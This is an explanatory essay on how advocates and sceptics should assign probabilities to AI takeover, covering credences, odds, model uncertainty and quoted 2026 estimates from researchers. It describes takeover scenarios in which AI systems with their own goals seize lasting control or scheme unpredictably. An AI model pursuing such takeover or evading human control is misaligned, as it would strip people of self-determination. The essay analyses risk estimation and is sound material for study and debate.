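# How advocates and sceptics of AI risk should assign probabilities to AI takeover

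## What is being estimated when someone gives a probability of AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people died. This has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. People who build, study or criticise AI still give probabilities, informally called "p(doom)", that range from zero to above 99%. Advocates, who argue that the risk is high enough to demand action, use these numbers to try to persuade sceptics, who think the risk is very low or the case for it unproven. The dispute reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*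 (2026).

When advocates and sceptics discuss AI risk, the advocate often describes how a takeover could come about, and the sceptic finds the story far-fetched. The advocate then stops defending the story and asks whether anyone can be more than 95% sure that a takeover won't happen. Few people like to claim that much certainty about a fast-moving technology, so the sceptic hesitates. The advocate treats the hesitation as conceding a 5% probability, which is enough to justify alarm.

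Whether or not the sceptic should have hesitated, the "it" in the advocate's question has no agreed meaning, so there is not yet a definite claim to accept or reject.

### Credences, odds and events that happen once

A probability of AI takeover is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If someone packs an umbrella because they think rain is 30% likely, the 30% is their credence given what they know. A neighbour with a better weather map can reasonably have a different credence.

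A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 5% is 0.05/0.95, or odds of 1:19. Odds are useful near 0% and 100%, where percentages can make large differences look small. Going from 5% to 1% is a drop of only four points, but it lowers the odds about fivefold, from 1:19 to 1:99. Going from 50% to 46% is also a four-point drop, but it barely changes the odds. The difference between 1% and 5% is therefore significant in an argument over "a few percent".

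Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 5% if it rains on about one in twenty of the days when she gives a 5% chance of rain. One day's weather is almost no evidence about her calibration. A lasting AI takeover could happen only once, so nobody can check a probability of it this way on its own. At best, one can check the forecaster's record on other questions.

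One way to interpret a probability of 5% for an event that cannot repeat is as a betting price. A person with a credence of 5% should pay up to about £5 for a ticket worth £100 if the event happens, and should sell the same ticket for anything more. This is a problem for bets on AI takeover, because the ticket pays out only if takeover happens, when its holder may be dead or the money worthless. Bettors can avoid this by having the sceptic pay first. For example, the sceptic gives the advocate £90 today, and the advocate pays back £100 if the deadline passes without a takeover. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair to someone whose credence is exactly 10%.

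The other answer uses a comparison with a random draw instead of money. A person imagines an urn with 100 balls, five of them red, and considers whether a blind draw is more likely to give a red ball than the event is to happen by the deadline. If the red ball seems more likely, they replace red balls with white ones until the two seem equally likely. The number of red balls left is their credence in percent.

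Public comparisons are a rougher version of the urn. *List of p(doom) values*, published by PauseAI, which campaigns against the AI race, ranks people's figures alongside one trigger pull of Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumps. The one in six for Russian roulette comes from counting the revolver's chambers, and nothing comparable can be counted for takeover. The comparison can convey how strongly someone believes takeover will happen, but the belief still lacks the kind of evidence behind the revolver's odds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

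A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. Suppose a traveller has an 80% chance of missing her flight if her train fails to run, a 1% chance if it does run, and the train fails 5% of the time. Her overall chance of missing the flight is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, which is just under 5%. Either 80% or 5% can be the right answer to "how likely is she to miss it?", depending on whether the question assumes that the train fails. Similarly, "how likely is a takeover?" is a different question from "how likely is a takeover if someone builds superintelligence?", meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 20% likely by some date, and that takeover is 50% likely if it comes and impossible otherwise, would answer 10% to the first question and 50% to the second.

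### More than 95% sure of what?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, and as existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of existential risks include extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The event being estimated, AI takeover, does not correspond to either category. AI systems could rule over a living and even comfortable population, and a catastrophe such as an engineered plague that kills a tenth of humanity need not involve AI taking control of anything.

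These distinctions can change an estimate a lot even when one person makes all the estimates. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI models from human feedback, gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Someone could quote either figure as Christiano's "p(doom)". Both appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues for halting superintelligence.

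People also use "doom" to mean different things. According to PauseAI's list, it most often means a takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups extinction and permanent disempowerment under the name "extinction doctrine". Yet in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Only 21 people answered, so the percentage is unreliable, but the poll still shows that people who often discuss the subject disagree about what the word means.

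Estimates also cover different time periods. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives something like 20% for dying from AI before 2100. Her colleague Shane Legg, speaking in 2011, said maybe 5% and maybe 50% within a year of roughly human-level AI, a period that starts with an event rather than on a calendar date. Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, gives 50% over "an undefined time period".

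If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of the event within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.7% comes to about 7% over a decade and about 50% over a century. Mostaque's 50% has no stated period, so it is compatible with near-certain safety next year or with near-certain disaster, depending on the period the reader assumes. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the 10% from a well-known survey of AI researchers also has no date, so nobody can convert it into a yearly risk.

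Conditions are harder to spot, because speakers often leave them out. A figure might assume that the world carries on as now, or it might average over every way that governments and companies could respond. The book's website argues against single p(doom) numbers for this reason, and recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. It distinguishes sharply between thinking that people cannot prevent a catastrophe and thinking that they can but won't. This matters to sceptics too, because somebody who expects governments to step in will report a low overall number even if he thinks the path without intervention is deadly. Others can't then use his number to argue against intervention, because it is low on the assumption that governments will intervene.

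Finally, estimates differ in which causes they count, mainly in whether they include misuse by people. Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe in experts' accounts. Humans could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help is an example of misuse, not AI takeover, though many people's p(doom) would include it. A sceptic who finds the idea of rebellious machines absurd may still worry about such terrorism. If asked about "AI catastrophe", she will give a high probability that doesn't reflect how likely she thinks takeover is.

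A fully specified version of the advocate's question might be "Are you more than 95% sure that no AI systems will have gained lasting control over humanity's future by the end of 2036?" The answer should allow for every way the next ten years might go, including new treaties, and exclude disasters that people cause using AI as a tool. A sceptic can consistently answer yes to this question and no to several similar ones.

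### How a chance of catastrophe became a chance of extinction

One often-repeated figure shows how easily these details are lost. In an interview summarised by CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% probability that AI could lead to a catastrophic event with far-reaching consequences for human civilisation. That description is broad. A war or pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would surely fit it, whether AI systems or people were to blame, even though most people would survive.

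In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really, really well. These add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future, so he was probably not carefully dividing up the possible outcomes. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI goes wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster".

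A year later, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), quoted the accompanying claim that the people running AI companies see a 10% to 25% chance that the technology "ends all human life". The range matches Amodei's, but the event is different, since neither a catastrophe for civilisation nor things going really badly amounts to the end of all human life.

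Campaigners have an interest in the stronger reading, but critics have slipped into it too. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) dismisses p(doom) figures as hunches expressed as percentages. She defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. His reported words do not support that figure for extinction, and his credence in extinction could be 2% without contradicting them, so anyone who defers to the entry or attacks it is responding to an estimate he may not hold.

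### What people said in autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, several prominent researchers publicly gave figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon in a post on X that Shendruk quotes. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote an essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Hinton spoke to the BBC and the Guardian, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered the interviews in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) and *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs, represents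 the sceptics.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Shendruk | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | none given |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none for the deaths; the next two to 10 years decide | none given |
| Christiano, in Wells | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | development goes on as fast as possible |
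| Christiano, in Patel | more like 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none; significantly higher at full speed without precautions |
| Hinton to the BBC, in 凤凰网 | 10% is not unreasonable | extinction | none exact; perhaps ten years or less | none given |
| Hinton to the Guardian, in 凤凰网 | 10–20% | extinction | the coming decades | none given |
| LeCun, in Scribner | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", not defined | none given | none given |

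Christiano is the only one who specifies nearly everything. By takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He treats deaths separately. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count the event as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did. His two figures look inconsistent only to a reader who ignores the last two columns. The three-year figure, a coin flip, assumes development at top speed and the one-year figure of 10% does not, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the risk for the years between. Constantin's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), includes the event and the deadline but omits the remark about full speed.

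He also told Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. A sceptic can therefore reject his conclusion either because she doubts that superintelligence will come so soon or because she doubts that it would take over if it came. An overall probability of takeover does not show which of the two she disputes.

Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, while Christiano's 50% in three years is about 21% a year. The annual rates therefore differ about twentyfold, although the stated probabilities differ only fivefold. The estimates also cover different events, since Hubinger is talking about extinction. Within a week, Shendruk had quoted his words correctly but restated them as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", six years before his deadline. She may have been thinking of Coxon, who,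 as Gaydio reported, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Hinton's figure, like Amodei's, has referred to different outcomes at different times. In remarks that Fortune reported, he gave a 10% to 20% chance "that these things will take over". In the Guardian interview, he gave the same range for extinction. He does not seem to regard it as a measurement in either case. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate, though he also thought it would be silly to say 1%. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. People would not get into a car, he said, if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Irving also disclaims precision, and says that his 50% reflects how many of the basic debates remain unresolved. Such numbers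 are still credences, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 10% and 15%.

Sceptics' estimates are no clearer. LeCun's view circulates in at least three versions, which make different claims. Scribner reports that he considers AI doom less likely than nuclear holocaust, PauseAI's list gives "less likely than an asteroid", and a mirror of Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values at PrivacyTools gives below 0.01%. Someone who thinks nuclear holocaust fairly likely could consider AI doom much less likely and still give it a probability of several percent. The Wikipedia table also lists zero for the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, without specifying an event or date.

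Others offer no figure. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. Harkness argues that humanity has survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs, so even a superintelligent AI seems unlikely to end all human life. This argument has some force against extinction, but it hardly applies to takeover, which could happen without anyone dying. Harkness herself worries about what such a system could do to fragile power grids and airports.

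The mathematician Timothy Gowers defines the event more carefully than most but has not settled on a probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. He explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he did not really know how worried he should be.

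## Must a sceptic grant at least a few percent?

Many people share Gowers' uncertainty about how worried to be. Advocates argue that someone who doesn't know whether AI will take over can't also be almost certain that it won't, as a credence of 0.1% implies. On this argument, an honest person who doesn't know should give a higher number, and a few percent looks like the minimum.

Admitting uncertainty does rule out some very low probabilities, but the argument doesn't establish how low a probability can reasonably be. The advocate needs a further reason for the last step, which sets the minimum at a few percent.

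### Chappell's four premises

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, spells out a minimal version of the argument:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and nobody should assume that politics will. Reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive long afterwards.
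3. Even if progress is slower and smoother, people could gradually lose control over their future.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible risk.

He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

The 1% here is the probability that superintelligence arrives, and takeover is a further step. A reader who gives 1% to superintelligence within five years and 20% to takeover if it arrives should give 0.2% to takeover by that route. She can accept all four premises and still be far below "a few percent". Chappell wrote for people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, so this need not undermine his argument, but it is a problem for an advocate who cites him in support of 5%.

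The first premise drew the most resistance from readers. A commenter, fergusq, replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the starting probability for any one of them is far below 1%, and that current language models don't justify raising it much. He pointed out that Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do in 1843, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to come in a decade that has already seen startling progress, and in which experts take the prospect seriously, than in one picked at random. He thought Lovelace's contemporaries should also have allowed some chance of continued rapid progress, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle.

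David Mathers, arguing on Chappell's side in the same discussion, roughly calculated the chance of human-level AI in the next decade. He supposed a 25% chance within a hundred years, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, then cut the figure for the next decade fivefold to be cautious, leaving 0.5%. Mathers considers this enough to worry about, but it is lower than the 1% that Chappell treats as a minimum for five years. Both men were writing in January 2026. By November, Christiano was giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. A sceptic who accepts his estimate can keep her credence in takeover below 1% only if she thinks takeover is less than 3% likely once superintelligence exists, so the second premise matters much more to her than the first.

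That premise contains no number, and "confident" is hard to translate into one because people use the word more strictly when more is at stake. Few people would feel confident boarding an aeroplane that had a 1% chance of crashing, but most would be confident of a weather forecast that was 99% likely to be right. Someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence can therefore agree that she isn't confident of survival, and so can someone who thinks the chance is 50%.

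Chappell does give figures in another essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, which considers several ways to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe this century. One could extrapolate from humanity's survival so far, which gives a low number, or infer from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations that intelligent species tend to die out, which gives a high one. One could also defer to experts or judge the arguments directly. Chappell doesn't know which approach is best, so he divides his credence among them, and the ones that give high estimates raise his total because he can't rule them out. He finds anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable and leans towards 1%, while admitting that these are "basically made-up numbers".

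His range covers catastrophes of every kind, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so AI's share must be smaller. The range also starts at 0.1%, a probability that the argument from uncertainty was supposed to rule out. He limits the advice to people who, like him, have not studied the subject closely, and he accepts that those who have may reasonably hold a more extreme view in either direction.

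### When the sceptic's own argument may be wrong

A sceptic who has studied the subject will usually have an argument for her low probability. She might think that language models can't lead to superintelligence, or that people would switch off a misbehaving system long before it became dangerous. The advocate can reply that her argument might be mistaken. The chance that it is mistaken is called model uncertainty, and a formula exists for taking it into account.

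Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the formula for scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a huge disaster. Such a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*A*) × P(*X* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*X* given not *A*).

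In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

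Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk of AI takeover at 0.1%, and would put the risk at 10% if the argument were flawed. Her overall credence should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. The advocate has made real progress, because this is about eleven times the 0.1% she started with. But to reach 5%, she would have to think takeover about 49% likely if her argument were flawed.

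The table gives her overall credence for other choices. In every case the argument, if sound, puts the risk at 0.1%.

| How sure she is of her argument | Risk of 1% if it is flawed | Risk of 10% if it is flawed | Risk of 50% if it is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 15% |

None of these numbers is zero, and only two of the nine reach 5%. The sceptic's uncertainty about her own reasoning therefore rules out zero, but it supports 5% only if she also estimates a high risk in the case where she is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this risk is the hardest quantity to estimate, and advocates and sceptics will estimate it very differently. If the sceptic is wrong that language models can't lead to superintelligence, then superintelligence may come, but she may have separate reasons to doubt that it would take over.

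One of their own cases shows that a flawed argument for safety need not mean danger. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States began work, physicists estimated that the risk of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe without destroying stars and planets. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

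Still, a sceptic would be unwise to claim that her argument is almost certainly sound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. Arguments about what AI will do in the 2030s are surely less reliable than an average biomedical paper, so a 90% chance of being sound is generous for most of them. The possibility of a flawed argument matters even more when the argument gives an extremely small probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is dozens of orders of magnitude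 higher.

A second argument can reduce the effect. If she has two independent arguments and is 90% sure of each, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if at least one holds and 10% if neither does. Her credence is then about 0.2%. But her arguments may not be independent. If she expects AI to stay weak and people to keep control of it, rapid progress could undermine both beliefs.

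The formula can also lower advocates' estimates. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument that takeover is 99% likely, and who would say 10% if the argument failed, should give about 90% overall. Model uncertainty raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones because almost any alternative is less extreme. It hardly moves an estimate of 10% or 20% unless the alternative is very different.

### How sure can anyone be about the future?

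The argument from uncertainty was originally aimed at people who gave human-level AI this century a probability of one in a million or less. Scott Alexander made it in 2015 in *On Overconfidence*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He cited experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and stated how sure they were. Those who claimed to be 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time.

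He also suggested a test. Someone who gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong should be able to make a million similar claims and expect to get one wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, a million predictions about the next century of technology would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and nobody could make that many predictions and be wrong only once.

By the same arithmetic, a moderate sceptic has a much easier task. At a credence of 1% she has to write a hundred predictions, which fill four pages. At 0.1% she needs a thousand, or forty pages. If she predicted which technologies will not arrive in ten years, making only one error in forty pages would be impressive but not absurd, since most imaginable technologies do not arrive in any given decade. Alexander does have embarrassing examples of confident dismissals, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford calling nuclear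 power "the merest moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. But people remember these dismissals because they were wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the thousands that turned out to be right.

Alexander accepts some one-in-a-million claims. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket won't win, because the rules fix the odds. An atheist can likewise give a very low probability to one particular god, since many other gods are just as possible. Such confidence is justified when someone has a good model of the situation and good reason to think it is the right one.

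Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, thinks that large systems often justify such confidence. In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, he objects to the widespread assumption that an unprecedented catastrophe must have at least a 1% or 5% chance because smaller ones have happened. The probability that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Chau argues that, similarly, as complicated systems grow, the probability of many outcomes approaches either 0 or 1, with only a narrow range of conditions in between. His real-world evidence is the history of scientific and industrial revolutions, all of which ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

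Chau reports that Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that however large the system is, the person thinking about it is a small system, whose reasoning fails far more often than one time in a trillion. Nanda is a firm atheist, but he would put the chance that long deliberation would change his mind above 10⁻²⁰. Chau answers that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. He thinks general doubt about human reasoning is better suited to questions such as the existence of God, where evidence is hard to collect.

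Nanda has the stronger argument about one-in-a-trillion claims, as Chau's own coin example shows. The calculation assumes that the coins are fair and land independently. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has swapped them all for two-headed coins. The probability of 40 heads is then about one in a million, roughly a million times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the chance that those assumptions are wrong. The forces that might produce a takeover could be linked in a comparable way. If several companies train their systems by similar methods under similar competitive pressure, a failure at one makes failures at the others more likely, and multiplying the chances as if they were independent would give far too low a number.

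But the two-headed coins raise the probability only to one in a million, not to 5%. How much Nanda's reply raises the estimate depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and what happens if it is.

Chau's mathematics also favours the sceptic less than he suggests. If large systems push probabilities towards 0 or 1, the probability of takeover might be near 1. Someone who knows only that the probability is extreme, and is 97% confident that it is near 0, should have a credence in takeover of about 3%. To be more certain, she needs evidence about which extreme applies. Chau's history provides some, but not enough for the confidence he wants. Under Laplace's standard rule for unbroken runs, the probability of an exception after *n* cases without one is 1 in *n* + 2. If fifty revolutions had all levelled off, there would be about a 2% chance that the next one wouldn't. That would be the chance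 of superintelligence, and takeover would be a further step. One of Chau's readers also asked why he left out a less comforting precedent, the disappearance of every other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived.

### The trouble with a minimum

A person should be more than 95% sure that aliens won't land on Earth in the next ten years. If someone asks her and she hesitates because the question is odd and she doesn't want to sound arrogant, her hesitation isn't evidence of aliens. Advocates ask sceptics the same kind of question about AI takeover, so a sceptic's hesitation alone doesn't show that the probability of takeover is at least 5%.

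Alexander used aliens to make the opposite point in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, and that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and there would be no past cases to count, but it would still be foolish not to worry. A person could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of them fatal, but that would not make the danger 1%, because the items need not be equally likely.

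Somebody has seen the ship in Alexander's alien example, but not in the stranger's. Advocates think today's AI systems are evidence comparable to the ship, and many sceptics think there is no such evidence yet. They can settle this only by discussing AI. The advocate avoided that discussion when, after the sceptic had found his story far-fetched, he asked whether the sceptic would grant it at least a few percent.

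An advocate who insists that no such catastrophe can ever deserve a probability below 5% is setting a general minimum for credences, and general minimums lead to contradictions. Suppose 25 different disasters could each be the first to end human control of the planet. At most one can be first, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but a minimum of 5% for each would bring the total to at least 125%.

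The effect of a floor also depends on the period it covers. If takeover has at least a 5% chance every year, given that it hasn't happened yet, humanity's chance of avoiding it for fifty years is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or less than 8%. If the 5% floor applies once to the whole fifty years, the yearly risk can be as low as about 0.1%. The advocate has no principled reason to choose a year, a decade or a century, yet applying the floor every year instead of once raises the minimum fifty-year risk from 5% to more than 92%.

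Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, makes the same complaint in a related debate, about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. When the philosopher David Thorstad says that the evidence for this is thin, its defenders reply that it surely deserves at least some modest probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough for their purposes. He responds with the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas songs, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thorstad argues that people could make countless strong claims about the distant future, and that most of these exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities. An unsupported claim therefore starts with a negligible probability, and anyone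 who wants to give it 1% has to argue for that.

Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticises, replied under the post that he had offered 1% as an illustration for readers whose starting beliefs were close to his own, not to persuade someone who considers the right figure negligible. He also thought that the time of perils was far more credible than the time of carols. Most people would agree with him about the carols, since nobody has given a reason to expect them, while people do have reasons to want and work towards lower risks.

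An advocate can defend 5% for AI takeover in a similar way, by saying that the minimum applies only to hypotheses with serious arguments behind them, and that takeover is one of the few. This avoids the contradictions as long as no more than twenty such hypotheses exclude one another, since twenty at 5% each already add up to 100%. But an argument that deserves a careful reading may still deserve very little credence. The sceptic can therefore ask whether the arguments for takeover justify 5% or only 0.5%, and the advocate has to go back to defending them.

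In *On Overconfidence*, Alexander discusses a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate, calls "privileging the hypothesis". It means treating one possibility out of a huge number as a leading candidate without the evidence to justify it. Alexander's example is a Christian who says that Jesus either is God or isn't, so the chance is 50%. Sceptics can make a similar charge against advocates, that they single out AI takeover from all the ways the century could go without enough evidence.

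The charge is fair against a particular story, such as one in which a chatbot secretly orders the parts for a doomsday weapon, but it is weaker against takeover in general, which could happen in many ways. One of Chau's readers named several routes to disaster, including a system trained towards a goal that turns out to be incompatible with life and one that begins to scheme unpredictably. He gave each a low probability and got a total that was low but not negligible. There are even more ways for the future to go without a takeover, as a sceptic may object, but their number is weak evidence against one. Alexander points out that around 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency before the 2016 election, yet it would have been silly to give Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance when polls singled her out. The probability of takeover likewise depends on whether comparable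 evidence singles it out.

### What "I don't know" comes to as a percentage

Some sceptics would rather not argue for a low number. They say they have no idea, and advocates tell them to express this as a probability. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the blogger titotal (2024) uses a thought experiment to show how this can go wrong.

A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. He says he doesn't know, but when she presses him, he tries to describe his ignorance. He gives a 1% chance that the true risk lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on, up to a 1% chance that it lies between 10% and 100%. A few days later, her newspaper runs a headline saying that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

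The journalist's arithmetic is correct. She turns the cosmologist's spread of possible risks into one credence by averaging them, weighting each by how likely he thinks it is. The average is about 0.43%, even though he thinks the risk is as likely as not to be below 10⁻⁵⁰. About nine-tenths of the average comes from the highest of the hundred bands, where the risk is between 10% and 100%.

If he had instead spread his credence evenly over ten bands, stopping at 10⁻¹⁰, the same method would have given about 4.3%. With a thousand bands, stopping at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have given about 0.04%. He knows equally little in all three versions, yet the answer varies a hundredfold depending on where he happens to stop. A commenter on titotal's post noted this sensitivity and tried a standard statistical recipe for total ignorance about a probability, which gives 50%. The commenter thought the cosmologist's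 real difficulty was that he had heard a clever argument that we live in a simulation and didn't know how much weight to give it, and that no formula for ignorance could determine that weight.

A sceptic who says "I don't know" about AI takeover has heard arguments and is unsure how good they are. If the advocate turns her uncertainty into 5%, most of that will come from the weight she gave the most alarming possibility, perhaps without much thought. Titotal illustrates this with Harriet, who is undecided among three views of AI. She gives 5% to a view on which doom is almost certain, 70% to one on which its chance is 1%, and 25% to one on which its chance is one in a trillion. Her overall credence in doom is 5.7%, and five points of that come from the first view. If she moved 4.5 points from the first view to the second, her total would fall to about 1.2%. It would be sensible to ask why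 she gave the first view 5% before quoting her 5.7%.

Titotal also worries that this way of reasoning favours risks that are hard to investigate. Astronomers can study asteroids, so they can put the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at perhaps one in a million this century. Nobody can study the makers of a simulation, so the cosmologist keeps giving his top band 1% and rates the shutdown thousands of times more likely than the impact. If he finds 1 in 230 absurd, he doesn't really give the top band 1%, and he should lower that figure rather than blame the averaging.

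### Who has to prove what

Under Chappell's post, fergusq said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Mathers wasn't convinced that the burden lay with people who see a non-negligible chance of human-level AI in the next decade, given that serious scientists are trying to build it. Advocates sometimes go further and demand that developers prove their systems safe. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes an opposing attitude among AI researchers, that everything will be fine by default and nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger.

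Burdens of proof make sense in decisions about what to do. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. A doctor who thinks a patient with chest pain has a 5% chance of a heart attack should order tests, because missing one could be fatal. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should act on it. One of its examples is the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had only their professional judgement to draw on, not large statistical trials, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

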